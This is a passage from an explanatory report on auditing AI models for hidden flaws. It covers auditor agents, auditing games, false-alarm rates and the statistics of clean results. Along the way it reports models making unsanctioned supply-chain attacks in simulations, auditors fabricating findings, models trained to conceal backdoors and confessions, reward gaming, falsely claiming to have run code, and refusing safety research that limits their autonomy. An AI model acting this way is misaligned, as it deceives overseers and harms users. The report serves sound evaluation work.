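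Auditor agents can manufacture problems as well as miss them. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded auditor agents for finding alarming behaviour, and the agents learned to manufacture it. A person who reads the transcripts can often spot a manufactured finding, but will find it harder to notice a scenario that the auditor agent should have pushed further.

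### Petri 3.0 and audits before release

The third version of Petri separates the auditor and the target so that users can modify each one independently, and it incorporates Bloom. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom now writes the seed instructions and scoring dimensions that Petri's auditor and judge use. An add-on called Dish makes the tests more realistic. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that the add-on runs the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with the system prompt and tools it would have in actual use, so the auditor agent no longer controls those parts of the scenario.

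Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI also audits its models. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and use.

The UK AI Security Institute has adapted Petri for its own tests. In the case study by Souly and colleagues, the targets were four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. Each acted as a research assistant at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers chose the purpose and method of the research, whether it threatened to replace the target, and whether the target worked alone. The judge model flagged some transcripts as sabotage. People read a sample of these and found that all were false alarms, and the institute reported no confirmed sabotage. Reading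 flagged transcripts corrects false alarms, but it cannot find sabotage that the judge missed. The audit also found that two of the Claude models often refused to help with safety research, for example when its purpose was to reduce models' autonomy, and these refusals were easier to confirm.

In September 2026 the institute published a more worrying result. After several incidents in which AI systems had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests, it used Petri to see whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do the same. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects, although its instructions were only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. The tests took place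 before the model's public release, with every action simulated and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports the rate, which applies only to these simulations. The model made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, has sections on alignment evaluations by the institute and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

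## How often automated auditors find a known flaw

The UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra would attack simulated software projects, but it could not know what its audit had missed. In auditing games, researchers can measure misses because they planted the flaw themselves. They usually also train the model to hide it. The auditors' hit rate is the share of attempts in which they correctly identify the flaw.

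Human auditors are hard to study with these games because someone who has learned the answer cannot play the same game again, and there are too few experts for a statistically useful experiment. An AI auditor can start afresh each time, so researchers can run it many times on the same model, then again with one more tool, and compare how often it finds the flaw.

### Anthropic's first auditing agents

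Anthropic published results for three such agents in July 2025. Its investigator agent had to find a model's hidden goal, a task at which three of four human teams had succeeded. The agent succeeded 13% of the time, partly because it tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

The higher figure comes from running more investigations, and pooling them may have raised the success rate less than it could have. If investigations succeeded independently, four would have a 43% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴), and ten would have a 75% chance. So if Anthropic pooled more than a handful, either the investigations tended to fail in the same way or some correct answers were overlooked among the wrong ones.

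Researchers told Anthropic's evaluation agent which behaviour to look for. Anthropic reports that in 88% of runs, the agent built a test that could distinguish a model with the planted behaviour from a model without it. That is a good result for an auditor who already suspects a specific flaw, but it doesn't measure how often the agent would discover an unknown one.

The third agent, which searched broadly for anything worrying, found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review.

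Anthropic warns that it used the hidden-goal game both to develop and to test the investigator agent, so the agent may do worse on unfamiliar models. The sample is also small, with ten planted behaviours and one hidden goal.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench*, released in February 2026, is a much larger set of games, with 56 target models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third gives Anthropic researchers only praise but treats everyone else normally. The targets in the main experiments are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

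The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, such as slanting its answers in Russia's favour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests that had found the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4.

At first, the models trained on documents mentioned their hidden behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations did so for about 9%. The researchers therefore used two methods to train the models not to confess. Supervised fine-tuning gave them discreet answers to imitate. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also gave them examples of confessions to avoid, and reduced the confession rates to about 2% and 1% respectively. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways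 of suppressing confessions produced 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most settings it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it had to narrow its findings to ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Each setting had 16 runs per target, so every overall success rate is based on 896 investigations.

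| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies with the opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Replies from the target with its internal activity pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

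The third-best tool starts the target's answer for it. The two best make the target do something other than answer as an assistant, the role in which it learned to keep quiet. For example, when one of them makes the model that flatters Anthropic researchers write the user's side of a conversation, the model invents users who say they work at Anthropic. The auditor can then pose as such a user and see the favouritism. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with the weaker training against confessions, but it rarely found the behaviour with chat alone.

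Petri's low score is partly due to its scenarios. The default seed instructions mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, and few of the 14 behaviours resemble sabotage. With the Petri material, the auditor found the tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. It found excessive concern for animals in 37 of 64, compared with 60 using chat alone. Better-matched seeds would probably help, but whoever writes them would need some idea of the flaw first.

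### Why a good tool may not help the agent

The researchers also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test hardly improved the agent's success rate or even lowered it. *AuditBench* calls this a "tool-to-agent gap".

Part of the explanation is that agents use their tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simple version of text completion, the agent never used it. When agents could write the opening words of the target's reply, they often chose words the target would probably have said anyway. The successful versions of these tools relied less on the agent's judgement, because a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

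Tools can also distract the agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only chat. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted flaws. Pushing the target's internal activity towards honesty made it report faults it did not have, and agents wasted time on them.

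An agent may draw the wrong conclusion even from good evidence. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. A tool that labels the target's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the Petri summaries clearly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic, and agents mistook this for flattery.

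A developer who reports that its auditor "has access to interpretability tools" has therefore said little about how well the auditor works. A regulator would need to know how often the whole setup, including the agent, its instructions and its time limit, finds a known flaw.

### Why results collapse on the hardest models

The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessions, and 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and gone through KTO. On that harder group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

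The contrast is clearest with the best tool, text completion in batches, which found the flaw in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. This is probably because models trained on documents have read descriptions of their own behaviour, and asking them to continue raw text can bring those descriptions out. A model trained on conversations has only practised the behaviour, so it has less descriptive text to reproduce, and KTO makes it even less likely to admit the behaviour. The auditor then has to provoke the behaviour, which may appear only with certain users or topics.

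The same auditor with the same tool would thus have scored about 85% on a benchmark containing only the first kind of model, and about 31% on one containing only the second. Nobody knows which kind a model with a real hidden flaw would resemble, so any report of a hit rate should also describe the planted flaws.

### Results with stronger auditors

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a weak auditor by late 2026 standards, and *AuditBench* predicts that better agents will need less help with their tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) reports a new round of the hidden-goal game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits known errors in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes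 because it has learned that the reward model gives such recipes higher scores.

The researchers gave the auditor a new tool that translates the target model's internal activity into English. Agents with the tool could work out why the model behaved oddly without searching the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed, but they did not find significantly more individual quirks. Agents that could search only the earliest training data did better than agents that could search all of it, because the revealing documents were in the earliest data and agents with full access mostly searched the later stages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 2025 figures because they changed both the auditor and the software around it.

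The newest auditors can be very good at a narrow task. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a secret phrase in the prompt. Here the phrase made the target write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. For each target, a script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and produced a one-page list of the words most affected. From these pages, GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 models with the main backdoor and described the change correctly every time. A smaller open model that read the same pages flagged none.

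These targets had only 270 million parameters. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored models whose fine-tuning had changed only small add-on matrices, a common way to adapt a model with little compute. It also missed all 12 models in which the backdoor altered a single character of the address. A short rule-based script that read the same pages did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra in the main comparison, and the difference was not statistically significant. Part of GPT-6 Astra's success therefore came from the page, which Bulut had designed using models with known backdoors.

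### Knowing that there is something to find

The auditor in *AuditBench* was told that its target had a planted behaviour, but someone auditing a new model before release doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Bulut's earlier experiments suggest that this can matter a lot. An AI auditor picked out the backdoored model in all 17 pairs when it was shown alongside a clean one, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it judged each model alone. Having a clean model for comparison must have helped too, but real auditors often lack that as well.

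*AuditBench* also makes the task easier by giving the auditor ten guesses and counting a run as a success if any one of them is right. A developer's own researchers can test all ten, but a regulator given the same list would not know which to act on. The success rate does not show how often the guess the auditor considered most likely was right.

The auditor prompts in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) state only that a model "may have had" a hidden behaviour inserted, and they allow the auditor to report that there is none. But they also instruct the auditor to commit to the most likely behaviour "even if the evidence is weak". An auditor that follows this instruction will find more real flaws but also accuse more harmless models.

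### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. *AuditBench* acknowledges that training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces in its internal activity, whereas a flaw that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be more diffuse. But the researchers also trained these models to hide their planted flaws, and most natural flaws have not been hidden this way. The target models also had quirks that predated the experiment, so an agent that reported one of those might have found a real problem and still failed the game.

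A planted flaw may be so faint that failing to find it is only weak evidence of a poor auditor. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened smaller *AuditBench* models based on Qwen3-14B for how clearly each displayed its planted behaviour compared with the original model, then used seven of them.

Kane and colleagues also studied a natural flaw similar to the lie in the regulator's example. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Their ordinary test prompts did not reveal this behaviour, though an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that did. They instead trained the model on blatant examples of it, letting the training change only a small random share of the adjustable parameters. The idea is that a model will learn a behaviour more easily if it already has the tendency.

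With 5% of those parameters, the model's score for fabricating code runs was 64% of its score with all of them. For lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the earlier search had not found, the figure was zero. The method is promising, but the auditor has to name the behaviour in advance, and the researchers have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The result shows that a natural flaw can escape ordinary testing even when nobody trained the model to hide it.

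### False alarms

An auditor that flags every model will never miss a flawed one, so a hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless models that the auditor wrongly flags. Researchers can measure this rate only by testing the auditor on harmless models too. *AuditBench* alone cannot be used to measure it, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour.

Anthropic's sabotage game included two harmless models, as Treutlein and colleagues describe. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model. But two harmless models are too few to estimate how often an auditor makes false accusations, since an auditor who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

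Bulut's experiment is much better in this respect. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. Before building the test set, Bulut had decided that more than nine false alarms would count as a failure. Auditors with a less specific task can do far worse. *RSI Control* (2026) studied whether AI agents could secretly sabotage the models they were training. GPT-5.6 Sol had a false-alarm rate of 36% when it audited the finished models, and the paper concludes that such an audit "cannot stand alone".

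Even with a low false-alarm rate, most flags can be wrong when real flaws are rare. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested agents that look for customers trying to fine-tune a model for harmful purposes. The agents caught about 50% of the harmful fine-tuning jobs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose a company handles 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are harmful. The agents would catch 50 of those but also flag 999 harmless jobs, so only about one flag in 21 would be correct. The paper says that the agents need more work before companies can rely on them.

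The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If a researcher spends ten minutes reading a transcript, a developer can tolerate many false alarms. If a flag delays a release or leads to a public accusation, someone has to confirm it first, which uses up some of the time that automation saved.

### When the audit's own software is wrong

All these rates assume that the software behind the audit did what its authors intended. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, show how easily it can fail without anyone noticing. Their July 2026 case study concerns audits of benchmarks rather than AI auditor agents. They edited the questions in five safety benchmarks and checked whether the scores of two small open models changed only when they should. Along the way they found seven faults in their own software, which they sort into five types:

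- **Edits that change nothing.** The software relabelled the answer options, but the program that scored the model never read the new labels. On two benchmarks, every one of these edits had no effect, which would make the scores look perfectly stable.
- **Answers that the software cannot read.** On one benchmark, the software could interpret only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong. The score partly measured how the model phrased its replies.
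- **Scoring the wrong thing.** One model scored 0.99 on a test of social bias, which looks like near-perfect fairness. In fact the software had treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the model had chosen the stereotype almost every time.
- **Faulty margins of error.** The software treated original and edited questions as separate samples, although each edited question belonged with an original. This made the stated uncertainty unreliable.
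- **A number with two meanings.** On another bias test, changing a person's demographic group had no effect on a model's answers. The model might have been fair, or it might have been guessing, since its score was close to chance.

The researchers introduced one of the seven faults while repairing another. Their new scoring program looked for two words among the 50 that the model was most likely to write next. Usually neither word was there, so the program defaulted to the same label and reported that several kinds of edit had exactly zero effect. The researchers noticed only because they inspected the raw probabilities. They recommend that auditors publish a log of every such error, with the wrong number it produced and how much the correction changed it.

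The first version of *AuditBench* had a serious bug. When the researchers scanned 11,060 investigation transcripts from the first set of models, they found that in 20.3% of them the target model finished its reply and then made up one from the user. Almost all the cases involved KTO models. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training examples mistakenly used a user's message as the answer to imitate. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments, so the success rates above come from the corrected versions. In the worst-affected model, the share of test responses flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Without the scan, users of the benchmark might have attributed the effects of a data error to KTO.

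The model that grades the auditor's answers can also distort the hit rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the grader from the 2025 work gave too little credit to reports that relied on evidence from the target's internal activity. They rewrote its instructions, adjusted them until the grades matched their own on 22 reports, and then kept them fixed. Bulut avoided the problem by marking answers with a script, which was possible because each backdoor made one precise change. Hidden goals are harder to mark with a script because two correct descriptions of the same goal may share few words.

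AI auditors can also help find errors in the tests. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models together found 83.3% of the known errors in the BIXBench benchmark, while one of them, Gemini 3.0 Flash, found 45.8% alone. But this kind of check covers the questions and their instructions, whereas all the faults that Li and colleagues describe arose in how their software used or interpreted the benchmarks.

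## What a clean result shows about rare failures

Unlike researchers in an auditing game, a regulator reading a clean result doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find. The regulator has to ask how often the model could still fail without the audit having caught it. If the auditors sampled conversations independently and at random, the regulator can work this out with a short calculation.

Suppose the model lies in a share *p* of its conversations. A single random conversation contains no lie with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent conversations contain no lie with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, auditors rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that they cannot rule out solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

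*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three and describe the result as an upper limit "at 95% confidence". This means that if the true rate were above the limit, an audit of this size would come back clean less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

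The model in the regulator's example handles ten million conversations a day. Anthropic's January 2026 audits produced 362 transcripts per model. If 362 random conversations contained no lie, the model could still be lying in 0.82% of all conversations, or about 82,000 a day.

| Random conversations, none with a lie | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence | Conversations with a lie per day at that rate |
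|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295,000 |
| 362 | 0.82% | 82,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

To support a claim that the model lies in fewer than one conversation in a million, auditors would therefore need about three million clean conversations. To pass this test reliably, the model would have to lie much less often than the claim allows. A model that lies at a rate of one in a million conversations would pass only 5% of the time, and one that lies a tenth as often would still fail about one time in four. If auditors found one lie, they would need about 4.7 million conversations in total to support the same claim, and more if they decided to continue only after seeing the lie.

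### Why a real audit supports less

The calculation assumes that auditors sample from real use, but in a Petri audit people and AI agents write the scenarios. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that without some assumption linking the tests to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the real failure rate. Suppose a model lies only about programs that take more than ten minutes to test, and every scenario in the audit involves a program that takes less time. The model could pass any number of these tests and still lie to most users whose programs take longer.

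Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of similarity in wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. Some difference is expected, because test writers usually try to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

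When auditors write scenarios to provoke lying, it is often plausible that the model lies less often in real use. Auditors who claim this still need separate evidence for it, and the claim fails if something the scenario writers didn't think of makes the model lie.

Repeated trials also provide less evidence than independent ones. Anthropic's 362 transcripts came from 181 seed instructions, each run twice. If both runs of a seed always had the same outcome, the audit would contain only 181 independent trials, and the limit would double to 1.6%. Usually the outcomes are related but not identical. As a rough correction, Kaur divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of similar trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 prompts provide about as much evidence as 290 independent ones.

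Published results often omit the counts readers need to make this correction. In 2023, Anthropic sampled five Claude 2 responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four of the prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate a failure rate per prompt from this, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users encounter. In nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate given with exact counts of both failures and trials.

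The limit also depends on the judge model. If the judge catches only half of all lies, the upper limit on the true rate of lying doubles, because the audit bounds only the rate of lies that the judge can detect.

### What cheaper trials change

Reading three million transcripts at twenty minutes each would take one person about 500 working years. With AI agents, the main cost is computing. If a conversation cost ten cents, three million would cost $300,000, which a large developer could afford. Automated audits can therefore establish tighter upper limits on failure rates than any human audit could. The UK AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that saves computing by running more trials where results are uncertain and stopping where they are already precise.

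The savings don't help much if the trials are too alike. Suppose a developer runs 300 seed instructions 10,000 times each. If runs of the same seed have a correlation of 0.1, the three million conversations are equivalent to about 3,000 independent trials under Kaur's correction. A clean result then limits the rate of lying to about one in a thousand conversations, rather than one in a million. Running each seed another 10,000 times would hardly lower that limit, because only new seeds add much information.

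Auditors can avoid this by generating a fresh scenario for every trial. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for doing so. The user writes a program that defines a large population of prompts, and the software draws independent samples from it. Standard statistics then produce a certificate, a range for the rate of some behaviour with a stated level of confidence. In one test, the researchers found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small open model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when prompts tried to extract it.

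Such a certificate covers only the population of prompts that the program defines. If those prompts are unlike real use, the certificate can be precise without measuring how the system behaves in practice. A regulator can at least read the definition and object to it, which is harder with a few hundred scenarios that an auditor agent improvised.

People may also have to confirm what the judge flags. A judge that wrongly flags one honest conversation in a thousand would produce 3,000 false alarms in three million conversations. At twenty minutes each, someone would have to spend 1,000 hours reading them before the result could be called clean.

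### How much a clean result should change the odds

A regulator deciding whether to allow a release may want to know how much a clean result should reduce the odds that the model is dangerous. Kaur calculates this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the odds before the audit by this ratio gives the odds after it. For *n* clean trials the ratio is:

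[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

Here *p*ᵤ is the failure rate of a dangerous model and *p*ₛ that of an acceptable one. A ratio close to 1 means the result is almost useless.

A clean result on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, is much stronger evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Suppose a dangerous model fails on one prompt in 100 and an acceptable one on one in 200. A regulator who started with even odds that the model is dangerous should lower that chance to about 7% after 520 clean answers. If the two rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers the chance only from 50% to about 44%.

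How low the ratio should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. By Kaur's rule, a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one should require a ratio of 0.01. If the acceptable rate is half the dangerous one, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials when the dangerous rate is one in 100, about 92,000 when it is one in 10,000, and about 9.2 million when it is one in a million.

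The formula also gives the rarest failure that a clean result can tell us about with a fixed number of trials. Kaur assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials. With that many, a clean result can't even halve the odds if the dangerous rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks in such cases and look for other kinds of evidence.

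This is sound advice for fixed sets of prompts, but the boundary depends on how many trials the auditor can afford. With ten million independent trials, the boundary would fall to about one in seven million, well below the rate in the regulator's example. As trials get cheaper, making them independent and realistic may become harder than paying for them.

Kaur also defends benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. For common failures, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of one in 100, a dangerous model would fail about five times, so a single failure suggests that the model is the safer one. If the dangerous rate is below about one in 750, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. This comparison applies only to claims about rates, since one lie still refutes a claim that the model never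 lies.

### Why separating safe and unsafe models matters

Adding more prompts strengthens a clean result slowly. It is usually better to find a test that dangerous models fail and acceptable models pass. Kaur's formula applies to such a test if the two failure rates are replaced with two elicitation rates, which are the chances that the whole testing procedure provokes the bad behaviour in a dangerous model and in an acceptable one.

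Suppose a trial flags a dangerous model with probability 0.9 and an acceptable one with probability 0.1. A clean result then has a probability of 0.1 for a dangerous model and 0.9 for an acceptable one, so it divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds, so one clean trial provides log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits. If a dangerous model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence.

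Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. In this example that corresponds to the 0.9, which is not enough on its own to interpret a clean result. If the same procedure also made 85% of acceptable models misbehave, one clean trial would provide 0.58 bits of evidence, and five would provide less than a single clean trial of the better test. If both rates were 0.9, a clean result would provide no evidence.

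Bulut measured how often GPT-6 Astra flags models with and without backdoors. The results imply that when it doesn't flag a model, the odds that the model has the main backdoor fall by a factor of about 6.6, or 2.7 bits. It missed every backdoor in small add-on matrices, so a clean result is no evidence against that kind, and repeating the audit would not help.

A trial in this analysis is a whole campaign. A red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and so has an auditor agent that repeatedly rewinds a conversation. Kaur counts a new campaign as independent if it starts afresh with a different operator or random seed. That may be too lenient for AI auditors, because two runs of the same agent can share a blind spot.

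To measure the first elicitation rate, auditors need a model they know has the flaw. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. Even a measured rate would be too high for the target if the target, when it suspects a test, behaves better than the reference model does. The second rate is harder to estimate because someone has to decide which models are acceptable.

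A test that separates models well doesn't give the regulator an estimate of how many lies a model tells per day. A clean result that provides 3.17 bits of evidence makes it less likely that the model tends to lie under pressure, but it doesn't distinguish a model that lies to ten users a day from one that lies to a thousand.

### Tasks with several steps

Some of the most serious risks require an AI agent to succeed at several steps in a row, such as entering a network, taking over a server and copying its data. Complete successes may be too rare to observe, so testers sometimes divide the task into milestones and give the agent a few tries at each one from a prepared starting position. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what failures at every milestone imply about an agent that can keep trying.

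An agent's chance of finishing a task with several steps depends on how much progress it loses when an attempt fails. Suppose a task has four steps, the agent has a small chance *p* of succeeding each time it tries one, and it makes *B* attempts at individual steps in total. If defenders rebuild the network after every mistake, the agent has to get all four steps right in a row, and its chance of finishing is roughly *B* × *p*⁴. If it keeps every password it has stolen, it has to succeed at each step only once, and its chance is roughly (*B* × *p*)⁴/24. When *p* is one in 1,000 and *B* is 100, the agent that keeps its passwords is about 40,000 times as likely to finish.

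Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a 2024 evaluation in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, those 40 failures are still compatible with an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone, which gives about a six in 100,000 chance of passing all four in a row. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the results support the claim that it has less than a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support the claim for only ten attempts.

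The gap widens for persistent agents. To keep the risk below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 clean trials if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none. An audit report that gives only the number of failed trials omits how much progress failures erase, which can matter more.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The milestones must be the only route to the goal, and the agent must not skip any. The agent must also be at least as likely to succeed from a prepared position as from any position it reaches by itself, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the audit does not test it. They cite earlier work in which milestone estimates understated how often agents completed whole tasks.

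A shared cause can make the independence assumption false. Suppose two steps both succeed on the 5% of networks that run a certain piece of outdated software, and both fail on all others. Testing each step separately on fresh networks and multiplying the success rates would give a 0.25% chance that the agent passes both, but the true figure is 5%.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Milestone testing belongs to a family of methods that estimate how often a rare event happens without waiting for it to occur. Another, importance sampling, makes failures more common on purpose and then corrects for it. For example, auditors can sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular lie, that lie counts as a thousandth of a failure. Auditors need the probabilities that both versions assign to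 each answer. The unsafe version must also be able to fail in every way the original can, since the estimate leaves out any kind of failure it never produces.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, object that existing estimates of this sort come with no proof of accuracy. They search for harmful answers by pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harm. They then calculate how likely the unmodified model would be to write each harmful answer they found, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token in the answer. The sum of the answers' probabilities is a proven lower limit on the chance of harm, even if the search missed most of the harmful answers.

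The method works for one fixed prompt at a time and requires access to the model's internal activity and a classifier that recognises harm. It also assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. This assumption fits instructions for building a weapon better than it fits lies, because a model may correct a false statement in its next sentence. Most importantly for governance, the method gives only a lower limit on how often a model fails. A regulator could therefore use it to block the release of a model that fails too often, but a developer could not use it to show that a model fails rarely enough to be released.

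For ordinary software, researchers can do better by combining sampling with mathematical proof, as Ray and Thakkar (2026) do in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* In their example, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of real traffic. Their tool proves in one step that the other 99.43% is safe, then samples only from the remainder, where each test is 176 times as informative. The tool's error limits also stay valid whenever testing stops, while many common limits are valid only if testers fix the sample size in advance.

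The tool needs a known distribution of inputs and code simple enough that parts of it can be proved safe. Auditors of language models can borrow some of the idea. Suppose the developer's logs show that the model runs programs in 2% of conversations, and suppose it can lie about its actions only in those. Showing that it lies in at most one in 20,000 of those conversations would then limit lies to one in a million overall, and would take about 60,000 clean trials instead of three million. But nobody can prove that the other 98% are safe, since a model may claim to have tested a program in a conversation where it ran nothing.

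### When a stronger attacker succeeds

A clean result also depends on which AI model did the testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built to measure how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. The network has stronger security than the institute's earlier simulation of a small company, and nobody deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run.

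After GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, it would have been reasonable to say that this model rarely breaks into this network, though even twelve failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of 22%. The failures didn't show that the network was secure. They all came from an attacker that wasn't good enough, so thousands more attempts by the same model would have revealed little about what a better one could do.

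The successes are much more informative. A single one shows that a way in exists. The institute had spent five months building and securing the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. By the same arithmetic as for zero failures, its success rate under these conditions is at least 78% at 95% confidence.

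The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching and a setup error gave it a head start. The 78% therefore does not estimate how often someone using the public version could break into a real company. The setup error also weakens the claim that a route in exists, because a route that depended on the head start might not be open to an outsider.

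The computing budget can matter as much as the model. When the AI Security Institute tested seven models on two earlier simulations, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A failure at 10 million tokens is therefore weak evidence that an attacker using ten times as many would fail. Auditors can report the model, tools and computing budget behind every failed attempt and repeat the test when any of them improves. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so cost is seldom a good reason to rely on an old clean result.

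## Whether a model behaves in use as it did in the audit

Even if an audit correctly counts every lie a model tells during testing, the model may treat its users differently. It may recognise the test and behave better than usual. The developer may have trained it on scenarios like those in the audit, or may change the model, its tools or its customers afterwards.

### Cues that give a test away

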